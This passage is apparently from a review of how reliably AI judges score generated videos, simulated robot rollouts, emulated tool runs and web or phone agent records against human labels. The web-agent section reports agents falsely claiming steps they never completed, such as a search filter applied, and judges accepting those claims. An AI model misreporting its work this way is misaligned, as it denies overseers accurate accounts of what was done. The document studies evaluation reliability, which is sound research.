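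The three panels are Gemini 4 Argon alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone, and a mixed panel of GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. Each panel answers the rubric checks and scores picture quality, aesthetics, content, timing and sound from 1 to 5. The overall score is the average of these five scores, and the main results average the three panels.

For the human vote, annotators saw the task and two agents' videos in synchronised players. They didn't know which agents had made the videos or how the judges had scored them. They could prefer either video, call a tie or say that both were bad. Diao and colleagues converted the clear preferences into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s and assumes that

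P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The fitted strengths are the ones that best explain the votes, so a win against a strong system raises a rating more than a win against a weak one.

The average of the panels ranked the first seven systems in the same order as the human ratings and reversed only the last two, giving a correlation of 0.98. Individually, the Argon panel had a correlation of 0.98, the Flash panel 0.80 and the mixed panel 0.90. Each panel includes a model that was also competing, but dropping a system's own judge changed only the last two places on the main leaderboard.

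This is strong evidence that the panels can sort systems into broad tiers. The exact match of the top seven is partly luck, because the human ranking is imprecise. The published win rates and intervals imply about 214 clear votes in total, or about 48 per system. That isn't enough to separate GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, or neighbours among the next five systems. If other annotators repeated the vote, some of these places would probably change.

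The 0.98 also applies only to videos that the agents delivered. The main leaderboard gives a missing video a score of zero, which drops Gemini 4 Argon from fourth place to seventh. Annotators never compared a video with a missing one, and the correlation between their ratings and this leaderboard is 0.77. Their ratings support the judges' assessment of quality, but don't show how heavily to penalise a missing video.

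The panels' 73.3% agreement with people on individual pairs is based on roughly 200 votes, so it has a margin of error of about six points. Agreement was 86% when the two scores in a pair differed by at least half a point, but only 63% when they differed by less than 0.2, as they did in about a third of the pairs.

A lead of 0.1 points over another film means very little, because it is close to the noise in the judge. Diao and colleagues re-encoded 30 of the videos without adding any defects and had the Argon panel score them again. The copies scored 0.12 points higher on average than the originals.

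Many of the disagreements involved two systems. People preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's videos 11 points more often. Missing audio probably contributed to Sol's gap, since 48 of its 213 playable videos had no audio track. The judges penalized silence mainly in the sound score, which makes up one fifth of the overall score. A video that loses three points for sound therefore loses only 0.6 points overall, while a person may feel that silence spoils the whole video.

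The scores also failed to identify unacceptable videos. When annotators called both videos in a pair bad, the panels gave them an average of 3.81, almost the same as the 3.83 for pairs with a clear winner. A minimum score of 3.5 would have rejected both videos in only 4% of the "both bad" pairs.

### How ties change the result

Published agreement figures for video judges range from about 50% to 97%, and much of that range comes from the design of the tests, including how they treat ties. The 73.3% in *VibeVideoBench* excludes pairs for which people didn't pick a winner and pairs the judge scored equally. The Flash panel tied on 46% of the pairs for which people did pick a winner, largely because 70% of its quality scores were 4s.

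The next table shows the figures from Diao and colleagues recalculated in two other ways. The first counts each of the judge's ties as half right, the expected result of a coin toss, and the second counts every tie as wrong.

| Judge | Ties | Ties left out | Ties resolved by coin toss | Ties counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 70.5% | 67% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 73.3% | 63% | 40% |
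| Mixed panel | 14% | 69.6% | 67% | 60% |
| Average of the three | 6% | 73.3% | 72% | 69% |

Flash is the best single panel in the third column and the worst in the next two. The average of the panels matches Flash's 73.3% and decides far more of the pairs, so it is much more useful.

*UVE* shows how much the test format alone can change a score. GPT-4o's 50.2% came from choosing among four options. Wang and colleagues also had it rate each video separately, using the probability that it would answer "yes" rather than "no" to a question about quality. GPT-4o was counted right if it gave the higher rating to the video people preferred, and it could earn partial credit when people called both good or both bad. It scored 75.7% on this measure, but random ratings scored 48.6%, compared with 25% for random choices in the four-way test.

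### How the choice of videos changes the result

Some researchers remove difficult cases before they test the judge. The annotators for *UVE* discarded any pair they did not feel confident labelling. This made the labels cleaner and helps explain why other people agreed with them 88.0% of the time. GPT-4o's 50.2% therefore came from pairs that people found clear. *VibeVideoBench* did not filter its pairs this way, so its 73.3% includes many pairs that were hard to judge.

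The spread of quality has a similar effect. Suppose that the true differences in quality between paired videos follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation d, and that the judge's error in estimating each difference is also normal, with standard deviation e. The judge then picks the better video with probability

1/2 + arctan(d/e) / π

If the differences between videos are typically half as large as the judge's errors, the judge is right 65% of the time. If they are equally large, it is right 75% of the time, and if they are twice as large, 85%. The judge is the same in all three cases, so a benchmark that includes a few very weak generators can show better agreement than one that compares only the leading systems.

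Wide score gaps are common when researchers test a new method. *Loupe* (Zeng, An and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that looks up facts and reference pictures before it writes a prompt for a video generator. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each video three times on a three-level scale. It gave the generator MiniMax-H3 a score of 32.80 out of 100 without the agent and 70.67 with it. People also preferred the agent's videos, at an overall rate of 82.33%.

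The judge and people therefore agree that the agent helps. The judge also gave the agent scores of 70.67, 70.60 and 69.60 with three different generators. People's agreement with the judge about the large improvement is not evidence that the judge ranked these three correctly.

Some tests don't measure how often people agree with each other. *VibeVideoBench* apparently collected one vote for most pairs. The panels disagreed with people on 27% of choices, and some of these must be close calls on which a second person would also have disagreed with the first, but we can't tell how many from a single vote.

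## Can judges tell whether a simulated action succeeded?

Recent judges correctly identify whether the robot completed its task in about 80 to 90% of recordings of real or simulated robots. Their verdicts match the real outcome much less often when a world model generated the video, partly because the video itself may show the wrong outcome.

### From a policy to a success rate

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) estimated a robot policy's success rate without running the robot. The method originally used GPT-4o as the judge, and later versions are called WorldGym.

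In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), Scardecchia and Yang reran one of WorldGym's tests with a newer judge. The test has 17 tasks with ten starting images each. From each image, the policy acts inside the world model, choosing its movements based on the generated frames.

After 40 frames, a program sends the judge the first, middle and last frames and asks whether the robot succeeded. The judge answers several times, and the most common answer becomes the outcome r. This is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and, on some tasks, 0.5 for a partial success. The estimated success rate is the average over all N rollouts:

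estimated success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

With one rollout from each starting picture, the sample size is 170. Even if every verdict were right, an estimate near 50% would have a margin of error of at least 7 points.

The world model's errors can build up during a rollout. Once the generated frames drift from reality, the policy responds to a scene that would never have occurred and may choose movements it would not have made on a real robot.

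### What WorldGym estimated

Quevedo and colleagues first tested GPT-4o on videos with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of the successes in video from LIBERO, a robot simulator, and 81% of those in RT-1, a set of real robot recordings. They report that it very rarely called a failure a success.

The researchers then ran OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy, in both the simulator and the world model. The world model had trained partly on OpenVLA's own runs, so the policy's movements resembled its training data. To produce movements less like that data, they added random noise to the policy's actions.

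| Policy | LIBERO tasks | True success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA | Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA | Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.1 | All | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.2 | All | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, noise 0.5 | All | 0% | 12% |

The method underrated the familiar policy on every group of tasks and overrated all three noisy versions. But it ranked the four groups of tasks correctly, and also the three noisy policies. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that it can rank policies even though its success rates are wrong.

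That conclusion doesn't hold when the original policy is compared with the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the original OpenVLA actually succeeded about 67% of the time, and the version with the least noise succeeded 9% of the time. The estimates were 42% and 50%, respectively. Their standard errors were 6 to 16 points, so the reversal may be chance, but the estimates still failed to show a real gap of more than 50 points. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to compare a new policy with an old one that the world model has already seen.

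The 2026 version of the work, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues), reports a high correlation between success rates in the world model and in reality, but still describes realistic interaction with objects as a challenge.

### Separating the two sources of error

In each rollout, the world model is wrong if the generated video shows a different outcome from the one that would really have happened, and the judge is wrong if its verdict differs from what the video shows. Comparing the verdict with the real outcome measures only the combined effect of these errors. If both occur on a pass-or-fail outcome, they cancel out and the verdict matches reality.

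GPT-4o's measured errors explain little of the underestimate on the long tasks. A judge that recognises 95% of successes and never mistakes a failure for a success would turn a true rate of 47% into 45%, but the estimate was 16%. Either the world model often failed to show the success, or GPT-4o was much worse at judging these videos than the ones used to test it. That test included simulator videos only from the object tasks.

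The overestimates are harder to explain. If the world model had shown every outcome correctly, GPT-4o would have had to mark about 46% of the failures as successes to turn a 9% success rate into 50%. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the overestimates to the world model, which they think is more likely to show false successes when the movements are unfamiliar. They give examples of its errors, including an orange that disappears and a stove that turns red before the gripper has switched it on.

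The judge's instructions may have contributed. The frames were only 256 pixels wide, so the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the identity of objects when necessary. If the task was to put a particular item in the basket, putting any item there counted as a success. A noisy policy that grabbed the wrong item would fail in the simulator, but GPT-4o could pass it.

The number of frames also mattered. An earlier version of the judge saw only the first and last frames, and its accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% on simulator video and from 65% to 83% on generated video. Generated video was therefore no harder for that judge overall, though the paper doesn't explain where the correct labels for the generated videos came from. To separate the judge's errors from the video model's, people would have to label what each generated video shows without knowing the real outcome.

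### Later judges on real recordings

Later researchers tested newer judges on real robot recordings before using them on generated video.

| Judge | Recordings | Frames per clip | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in *OSCAR* | 100 clips from RoboArena | 32 | 33 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in Scardecchia and Yang | 48 episodes from AutoEval | 3 | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

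GPT-5 matched 78% of the human labels and Claude Opus 5.5 matched 88%, but they tended to err in opposite directions. GPT-5 missed a third of the successes, while all six of Claude's errors were failures that it called successes. The clips, the prompts and the number of frames all differed, and GPT-5 had instructions to report a success only if the robot had fully completed the task, so these results don't show that Claude models are generally more lenient.

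Both tests used equal numbers of successes and failures, so the judges' accuracy would be different on a policy with a different success rate. If their error rates stayed the same, GPT-5 would be right about 89% of the time and Claude 76% on a policy that succeeds in 5% of its attempts. On a policy that succeeds in 80%, GPT-5 would be right 71% of the time and Claude 95%.

The formula for distorted success rates implies that Claude's judgments would give the weaker policy a success rate of 29% and the stronger one 85%. These judgments greatly overstate the success of weak policies, but they preserve more of the difference between policies than GPT-5's do. The figures are uncertain because the test included only 24 failures, so Claude's false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 45%.

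A single accuracy figure doesn't show these differences. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) lists what studies report about the judge or reward model that scores a robot's simulated attempts. It lists VLAW as reporting separate counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, but World-VLA-Loop as reporting only accuracy.

### When the final numbers look too good

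After testing GPT-5, *OSCAR* used it to judge 455 generated rollouts, one for each of seven policies in each of 65 real test sessions. The estimated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

This is surprisingly close for a judge that misses a third of successes. Even with a perfect world model, an estimate based on GPT-5's measured error rates would be within 1.7 points of a policy's true success rate only if that rate was between about 19% and 27%. Either most of the seven policies were near that range, or errors by the world model and the judge partly cancelled out, which may not happen with other policies.

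The correlation between estimated and real success rates was 0.85, but with only seven policies, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.98. An alternative version of the world model, which visibly distorted the gripper, the arm and the scene, had a correlation of 0.87. A high correlation over a few policies is therefore weak evidence that the world model shows events correctly.

### One judge on real and generated video

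*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* found that GPT-5.4 judged outcomes less accurately from generated video than from simulator video. The model was given 12 frames from each of 256 clips of a simulated humanoid robot. It identified 81.6% of the outcomes correctly from the simulator's own video. When two world models generated video for the same recorded actions, its accuracy was 64.5% on one and 66.4% on the other.

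The drop of 15 to 17 points includes both kinds of error. Suppose that GPT-5.4 reads generated video as accurately as simulator video, and that its mistakes are independent of the world model's. If a is the judge's accuracy and w is the share of clips in which the world model shows the correct outcome, then

accuracy on generated video = a × w + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

The last term covers the clips where two mistakes cancel out. With a = 0.816, the world models would have shown the correct outcome in about 73% and 76% of clips. If the judge is worse at reading generated video, the world models did better than this.

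To reduce the judge's share of the error, the researchers kept only clips that GPT-5.4 had judged correctly in the simulator's video. On a balanced set of 160 such clips, its accuracy on generated video rose to 70.6% and 75.0%. Some judge error probably remains. GPT-5.4 answered only once per clip, so some of its correct answers may have been lucky, and visual flaws in the generated video could still mislead it.

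In a separate test of 100 rollouts, GPT-5.4 recognised few or none of the real successes and wrongly passed only one failure from one world model and two from the other. The combination of world model and judge was therefore strongly biased towards reporting failure, the opposite of what happened with WorldGym's noisy policies.

### One judge, five world models

Another way to find the source of an error is to keep the judge the same and change the world model. Scardecchia and Yang used Claude Opus 5.5 with the same prompt to judge three policies in five world models. They compared the estimated success rates with real ones across 51 combinations of policy and task.

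These world models generate frames from random noise over several steps. With ten steps, the correlations with real success rates ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. With two steps, which take less compute, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.67. Since the judge was the same, most of this spread probably comes from the world models, although some kinds of visual flaw may cause more judging errors than others.

The three weakest models at two steps had correlations of 0.15 to 0.21. They ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on the real robot. But for any one policy, their correlations across tasks differed by at most 0.14 from those of the ten-step versions. The two-step versions were much worse than the ten-step versions at comparing policies, but not at identifying which tasks were hard for a given policy.

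The best ten-step model had an overall correlation of 0.62, but only 0.08 for the tasks of the policy RT-1-X. A user would have learned almost nothing from it about where that policy fails. These results come from one trained copy of each world model, so the models' ranking could change with another training run.

### People as judges of generated rollouts

Researchers can also remove the model judge and have people watch the generated rollouts. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, did this on a large scale. They took 324,000 short segments from the world models of more than 100 teams in a competition and joined them into full rollouts of about 20 to 30 segments, which makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 rollouts. Three annotators scored each one against the real run:

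| Score | Outcome | Quality of the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as in reality | Accurate movement and realistic physics |
| 2 | Same as in reality | Distorted objects, unrealistic contact or slightly wrong movement |
| 1 | Different | Stable, with the arm mostly following its commands |
| 0 | Different | Severely distorted |

A rollout with visual flaws scores higher than a realistic-looking one if only the flawed one reaches the right outcome, which suits a tool for estimating success rates. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that following the robot's actions accurately over a long rollout mattered more than short-term visual realism.

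The human labels are also imperfect. Annotators who know how the real run ended may judge an unclear generated ending to match it. The benchmark also excludes real rollouts whose outcomes were still ambiguous after a human check, so it omits some of the hardest cases.

Runway's *accelerating robot policy evaluation* also relies on human raters. Using the company's world model, they correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies and made small errors in ordering the other six. The study tested only the ranking, so it does not show whether people could estimate the actual success rates.

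### Physics is harder to judge than the task

*RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboJudge-Bench, the most detailed comparison of judges on this kind of video. The benchmark contains 800 videos of robot grippers, robotic hands and human hands, made by ten video generators. One annotator scored each video, a second reviewed the scores, and an expert settled the final labels.

Each video has two scores from 1 to 5. Physical adherence covers whether the hand or gripper keeps its shape, whether objects persist, and whether contact looks realistic. Instruction alignment covers whether the right hand or gripper acts on the right object and reaches the goal. In one example, a gripper moves realistically but fails to pack an item, and the video scores 4 for physical adherence and 2 for instruction alignment. In another, a human hand completes an insertion despite visible faults,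 and the video scores 3 for physical adherence and 5 for instruction alignment.

The researchers tested 29 existing judges. The table shows some of them, with Pearson's r and the mean squared error (MSE) against human scores.

| Judge | Physics: r | Physics: MSE | Instruction: r | Instruction: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 1.949 | 0.709 | 0.916 |
| Seed 2.1 Lite | 0.590 | 0.935 | 0.694 | 1.120 |
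| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 1.282 | 0.655 | 1.468 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.499 | 1.159 | 0.722 | 0.851 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 1.359 | 0.733 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open) | 0.431 | 1.664 | 0.676 | 1.345 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.179 | 2.639 | 0.357 | 2.442 |
| A program that always gives a 3 | undefined | 1.349 | undefined | 1.631 |

The last row is calculated from the paper's results for random scoring. Random scores from 1 to 5 have a variance of 2, so subtracting 2 from their mean squared error gives the mean squared error of always giving a score of 3.

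Only four of the 29 judges had a lower error on physics than this constant. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest correlation but a much larger error than the constant, so it was better at ranking the videos than at giving them the right scores. Its physics scores could help someone choose the best of several videos, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a video meets a minimum standard.

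Most of the judges in the table were better at scoring how well a video followed the instruction than at scoring its physics. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.73 for the instruction is not the rate at which it detects success, because the score combines reaching the goal with using the right hand and object, and gives credit for partial progress. GPT-5.5 matched the human score exactly on 48% of videos for the instruction and 33% for physics.

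Training on robot data was not enough to make a good judge. The seven models built for robotics scored at most 0.26 on physics and 0.52 on the instruction. A model that Ma, Qi and colleagues trained on human-checked scores did better than all 29 models on both measures.

### Should a judge overlook the world model's mistakes?

A judge that is weak on physics can score failed actions as successes. Suppose a simulated gripper closes beside a bottle and the bottle rises with it anyway. The final frame shows a lifted bottle, but a real robot would have left it on the table. A judge that checks only the final position will mark the rollout as a success.

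Some prompts may make this more likely. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o's verdicts as the reward for training a robot, and its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artifacts because of the video model's limits. The warning stops GPT-4o from failing a good run because a cup flickers, but it could also lead GPT-4o to dismiss an impossible grasp as an artifact and pass the run.

In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues give their judge a rubric meant to keep the world model's errors from affecting the verdict. With a rubric, a judge can ignore a change of colour but require contact before an object moves. It still can't determine an outcome that the video doesn't show. If the task involves a bottle that disappears halfway through the video, neither "success" nor "failure" is justified.

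An evaluation can let the judge mark such a rollout as unreadable and report those cases separately. If 40 of 100 rollouts show a success and 10 are unreadable, the success rate is between 40% and 50%, assuming the other 90 show the correct outcome. Forcing a verdict on the unreadable ones would hide this uncertainty.

Even a clear video can fail to show whether an action succeeded. *WorldArena 2.0*, which also tests world models as environments for training robots, asks them to predict touch signals because cameras can't reliably show contact, force and slip. For example, a gripper can appear to hold a glass firmly when the glass is about to slide out, and giving the judge more frames would not necessarily reveal this.

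### Tool results that a language model invents

The same difficulty arises when the simulated outcome is text. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, which tests agents that use emulated tools, such as email and banking software. GPT-4 generates the tool results, then reads the transcript after the run and grades how safe and how helpful the agent was.

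Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be valid failures in the real world. ToolEmu is useful for finding cases to examine more closely, but nearly a third of the failures it flags would be wrong or unrealistic.

*Athena* (2024), a study of how to make such agents safer, also used emulated tools. Its judge agreed with people more on safety (kappa 0.74) than on helpfulness (0.38). Helpfulness may be harder to judge because it depends on whether the agent finished the task, while a reckless request can be obvious before any tool responds. Kappa also depends on how common each grade was, so the judge may not account for the whole gap.

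These kappas measure how closely people and the judge agree about the transcript. If both read the same invented tool results, they can agree perfectly about a run that could not have happened.

Errors in a simulated result are harder to catch when the same model generates the result and grades it. Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes only old backups, but GPT-4 has wrongly learned that the command deletes current ones too. Its simulated output shows that all the backups are gone, and as the judge it then faults the agent for the loss. A judge with different training might have caught the error.

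Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem of errors shared by the simulator and the judge, because the same mistake can appear every time. Suppose that 10% of runs contain a false tool result. A separate judge that catches half of them leaves 5% of runs with an undetected error, while a judge with exactly the same knowledge gaps as the simulator leaves all 10%. Using different models to simulate and judge lets researchers change one and keep the other, as Scardecchia and Yang did with their world models. Researchers can also rerun some of the reported failures with real tools in a safe test account to check both the simulated results and the grades.

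## Can judges follow a procedure with many steps?

On tasks with many steps, judges can tell strong systems from weak ones, but they often give credit for steps that never happened. They are more reliable on recorded runs of web and phone agents, where good judges agree with people on about 84 to 91% of runs, provided they see enough of the run and can still read it.

### What a procedural verdict requires

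A procedure succeeds only if every required step happens, the order is workable, and the final state is right. Suppose a video should show someone weighing out 5 grams of powder. The person should put an empty dish on the scale, press the zero button, and add powder until the display reads 5.00. If the dish weighs 2 grams and the video skips the zero button, the display will read 5.00 when the dish holds only 3 grams of powder. The last frame looks almost the same either way, so a judge that checks only the end would pass both versions. Anyone who copied the faulty one would weigh out too little powder.

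A judge that checks every step will reject more correct videos as the procedure gets longer, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 3% of the steps that a video shows correctly and overlooks 30% of the steps that a video skips. If its errors are independent, it will pass a perfect ten-step video 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰) and a ten-step video with one skipped step 23% of the time (0.30 × 0.97⁹). With 20 steps, these figures fall to 54% and 17%.

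### Credit for steps that never happened

*LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video generators on 204 laboratory tasks. Each generator received a picture of the workspace and a written instruction. About half of the tasks have one to three actions and need roughly four seconds of video. The rest have four to ten actions and need about 12 seconds.

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, received four frames per second of video and a checklist for each task, averaging 13 items for short tasks and nearly 19 for long ones. It answered yes, no or unjudgeable to each item. Four people answered the same questions about every video. Any two raters gave the same answer 80.7% of the time, and experts then settled the disagreements.

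The overall score for a video is a product:

overall = core quality × completion × scene × safety

Core quality covers objects, actions, states and physics. Completion is 1 if the video meets every critical item, 0.5 if it misses one and 0 if it misses two or more. Scene and safety are each scored 1 or 0. The table shows the averages on a 100-point scale.

| Generator | GPT-5.6 Sol | People | Difference |
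|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 2.0 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 2.1 |
| Wan 3.0 | 44.4 | 37.3 | 7.1 |
| Wan 2.2 | 25.9 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 22.8 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| LTX 2.3 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 19.1 |
| LingBot Video | 19.5 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.4 | 5.8 | 13.6 |

Sol's scores were close to people's scores for the two best generators but far too high for the weakest. For object consistency in LTX 2.3's longer videos, the score was 40.9 from people and 83.0 from Sol.

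The scoring rule magnifies this leniency. Suppose a video fails two critical items, and the judge notices each failure 70% of the time. It will miss both 9% of the time and exactly one 42% of the time, so the average completion score will be 0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.30 instead of 0. The gap between 22.1 and 3.0 therefore doesn't mean Sol was wrong about most of the checklist.

Across the eight generators, the judge's scores and people's scores have a correlation of 0.98, mostly because of the wide gap between the top three and the other five. Among those five, the scores in the table have a correlation of only 0.59. On the long tasks, people's scores put LTX 2.3 last, while the judge's put it fourth.

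Within a single task, Sol and people agreed on the better of two generators 72.9% of the time, close to the 73.3% in *VibeVideoBench*. The 72.9% leaves out tasks where either Sol or people gave all eight generators the same score. These include at least 21 long tasks where people scored every generator equally, presumably at zero, but Sol gave them different scores, so the figure excludes some of Sol's most doubtful verdicts.

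Another judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave an average score of 34.5, even higher than Sol's 30.7, while people's scores average 21.4. Fu and colleagues also varied the number of frames. With two frames per second, Sol's average fell to 22.6, close to people's average only because its errors cancelled out. It still scored LTX 2.3 too high, at 21.1, and Wan 3.0 far too low, at 24.9 against 37.3 from people. With eight frames per second, Sol's average rose to 35.2, apparently because more frames led it to confirm more steps, including some that people rejected.

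### When the request doesn't list the steps

A judge may also fail because it lacks information about what the steps should be. In *VideoGen-Agent* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), three people compared each of 600 pairs of videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also supplied a training reward for the paper's agent, agreed with the majority on 92.0% of the pairs.

The procedural category includes a request for a tai chi practitioner performing "White Crane Spreads Its Wings". Agreement in this category was only 72%, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 100% in the multi-shot category, which tests whether a video shows the requested events in order.

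The judge could evidently follow a short sequence. But a multi-shot request lists its two or three events, while a procedural request may name only a technique. With 100 pairs in the category, the 72% agreement has a margin of error of about 9 points. Unusually close pairs probably don't explain the low agreement, because the three systems' average scores were about as close in a category that tests whether a named subject keeps its appearance, and agreement there was 98%.

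### Separate scores for steps, order and outcome

Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *WorldGuide*, present a system that makes a how-to video one action at a time and looks at each new clip before choosing the next action. Their judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, watches the complete video and scores it on four measures:

- Plan accuracy = 100 × sub-goals visibly achieved / steps in the reference plan
- Order = 100 × executed steps that respect their prerequisites / all executed steps
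- Repetition = 100 × needless repeats / steps in the reference plan
- Success = 1 if the final visible state shows the complete task achieved, otherwise 0

The reference plan is one valid way to do the task, and the judge may accept others. Separate scores can show where a video went wrong, but each is easy to misread alone. A video that completes one step correctly and then stops can score 100 for order, and a video in which nothing happens has no repeated steps. On a test of paper folding and block building, the generator MAGI-1 scored 75.0 for order but only 6.6 for plan accuracy.

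The success measure has the same weakness as checking only the last frame of the weighing video. On the folding and building test, a system called TempAct had a success rate of 24.5% but a plan accuracy of 7.6. With that average, at most 7.6% of its videos can have received full credit for their sub-goals, so the judge must have passed at least about 17% without crediting every sub-goal. Deria and colleagues describe a TempAct video in which a white boat-shaped object replaces the orange paper that someone should be folding into a boat. A judge that looked only at the end of such a video could easily pass it.

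No human checked the judge's individual verdicts. Deria and colleagues had four people rate how well nine systems completed 18 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5, and they regard the result as independent validation. The people and the judge agreed on the top two systems, WorldGuide and MiniMax-H3. But every person gave the judge's third- and fourth-ranked systems, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and Cosmos-Predict2.5, a 1 on every task. Across all nine systems, the rank correlation between the published average human ratings and the judge's success rates on the main benchmark is only about 0.22.

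Eighteen tasks are too few to be conclusive. A system that succeeds 12% of the time, the rate the judge found for HunyuanVideo-1.5, would fail all 18 about one time in ten. Still, the human study supports little beyond the judge's choice of the leaders.

A different judge, GPT-5.2, was given only WorldGuide's written plans and rated 91.8% of them as workable if carried out correctly. Gemini passed 33.3% of the finished videos, so a good plan is weak evidence that the video shows the procedure.

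### Recorded runs of web agents

A web-browsing agent leaves a record of screenshots, actions, and often written reasoning. The screenshots show pages that appeared during the run, so the judge does not have to allow for invented outcomes, as it does with robot rollouts generated by a world model.

*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected 1,302 runs by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks from five benchmarks. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or got stuck in a loop. When two experts labelled the same run, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

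The study compared 12 judges by precision, which is the share of runs passed by a judge that had actually succeeded. GPT-4o had the highest precision, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. It recognised 83.1% of the actual successes. Precision depends partly on how often agents succeed. On WorkArena++, where experts judged only 9 to 18% of each agent's runs successful, GPT-4o's precision was 63.0%.

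Fixed rules written for each task make the opposite mistake. They had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of successes. In one task, the rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so it would fail an agent that gave the park's name in a full sentence.

Neither the GPT-4o judge nor the rules could be relied on to rank the agents. On the WebArena benchmark, experts found that GPT-4o completed 42.3% of its tasks and Qwen2.5-VL completed 33.3%. Both methods ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher, with the judge giving it a success rate of 52.6%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4o.

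Many of the judge's errors involved a missing step. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the judge reported a purchase. In another, after several failed attempts to apply a search filter, the agent wrote that it had applied it, and the judge accepted this although no filter was active.

Judges were even worse at noticing unwanted extra steps. When GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

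### How much of a run should the judge see?

A final page may not show whether the agent applied the right filter earlier, but a long run can contain more than 100 screenshots. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, designed a judge called WebJudge to keep only the useful ones. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
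2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It decides on success from the requirements, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions.

Six agents attempted 300 tasks on 136 websites, and at least two people labelled each run. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict.

| What the judge sees | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
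|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot and actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| All screenshots and the agent's final answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Selected screenshots and actions (WebJudge) | 83.6% | 85.7% |

Agreement rose to 87.0% with a small open model trained to select the screenshots. The other two methods became much less accurate as runs by OpenAI's Operator agent grew longer, while WebJudge remained fairly accurate even at 80 steps.

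The middle row is low for other reasons besides the number of screenshots. That judge had no list of actions, and it also read the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues found that invented claims in those answers often led it to pass failed runs. The comparison therefore shows that WebJudge's combination works better, but not how much of the difference comes from having fewer screenshots and how much from avoiding the agent's invented claims.

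Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, came closer to isolating the effect of screenshot count. They collected 931 runs of phone agents in 59 apps, 53% of them successful, and tested six judging methods with five models. Their own simple method, which gives the judge the list of actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots, did best. It matched the human labels on 90.9% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 90.8% with GPT-5-mini.

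GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 83.8% with only the final screenshot, so including the intermediate steps added 7 points. The gain ranged from about 2 to 7 points across the models tested both ways. The researchers then varied the number of screenshots while keeping the total number of pixels the same.

| Screenshots | Share of original resolution | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/4 | 86.7% | 90.3% |
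| 48 | 1/16 | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| 192 | 1/64 | 82.5% | 86.7% |

The judge did about as well with 12 screenshots as with 48, and clearly worse with 192. The number of images may not be the cause, since each of the 192 was also much smaller and text on the phone screen may have become unreadable. Still, the result shows that adding steps isn't worthwhile if it makes every step harder to read.

More elaborate methods gave no clear benefit here. A method that showed GPT-5-mini every screenshot, with marks where the agent had tapped, scored 90.6% and used about six times as many tokens (the pieces of text and image data that a model processes) as the simple method. WebJudge scored 3.1 points below the simple method and used 20 times as many tokens. A method that relied mainly on text, listing the actions and the elements on each screen, still reached 88.2% with GPT-5-mini. Phone screens are largely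 labels and buttons, so a written list preserves much of what matters, but it would not do so for a video of someone pouring liquid.

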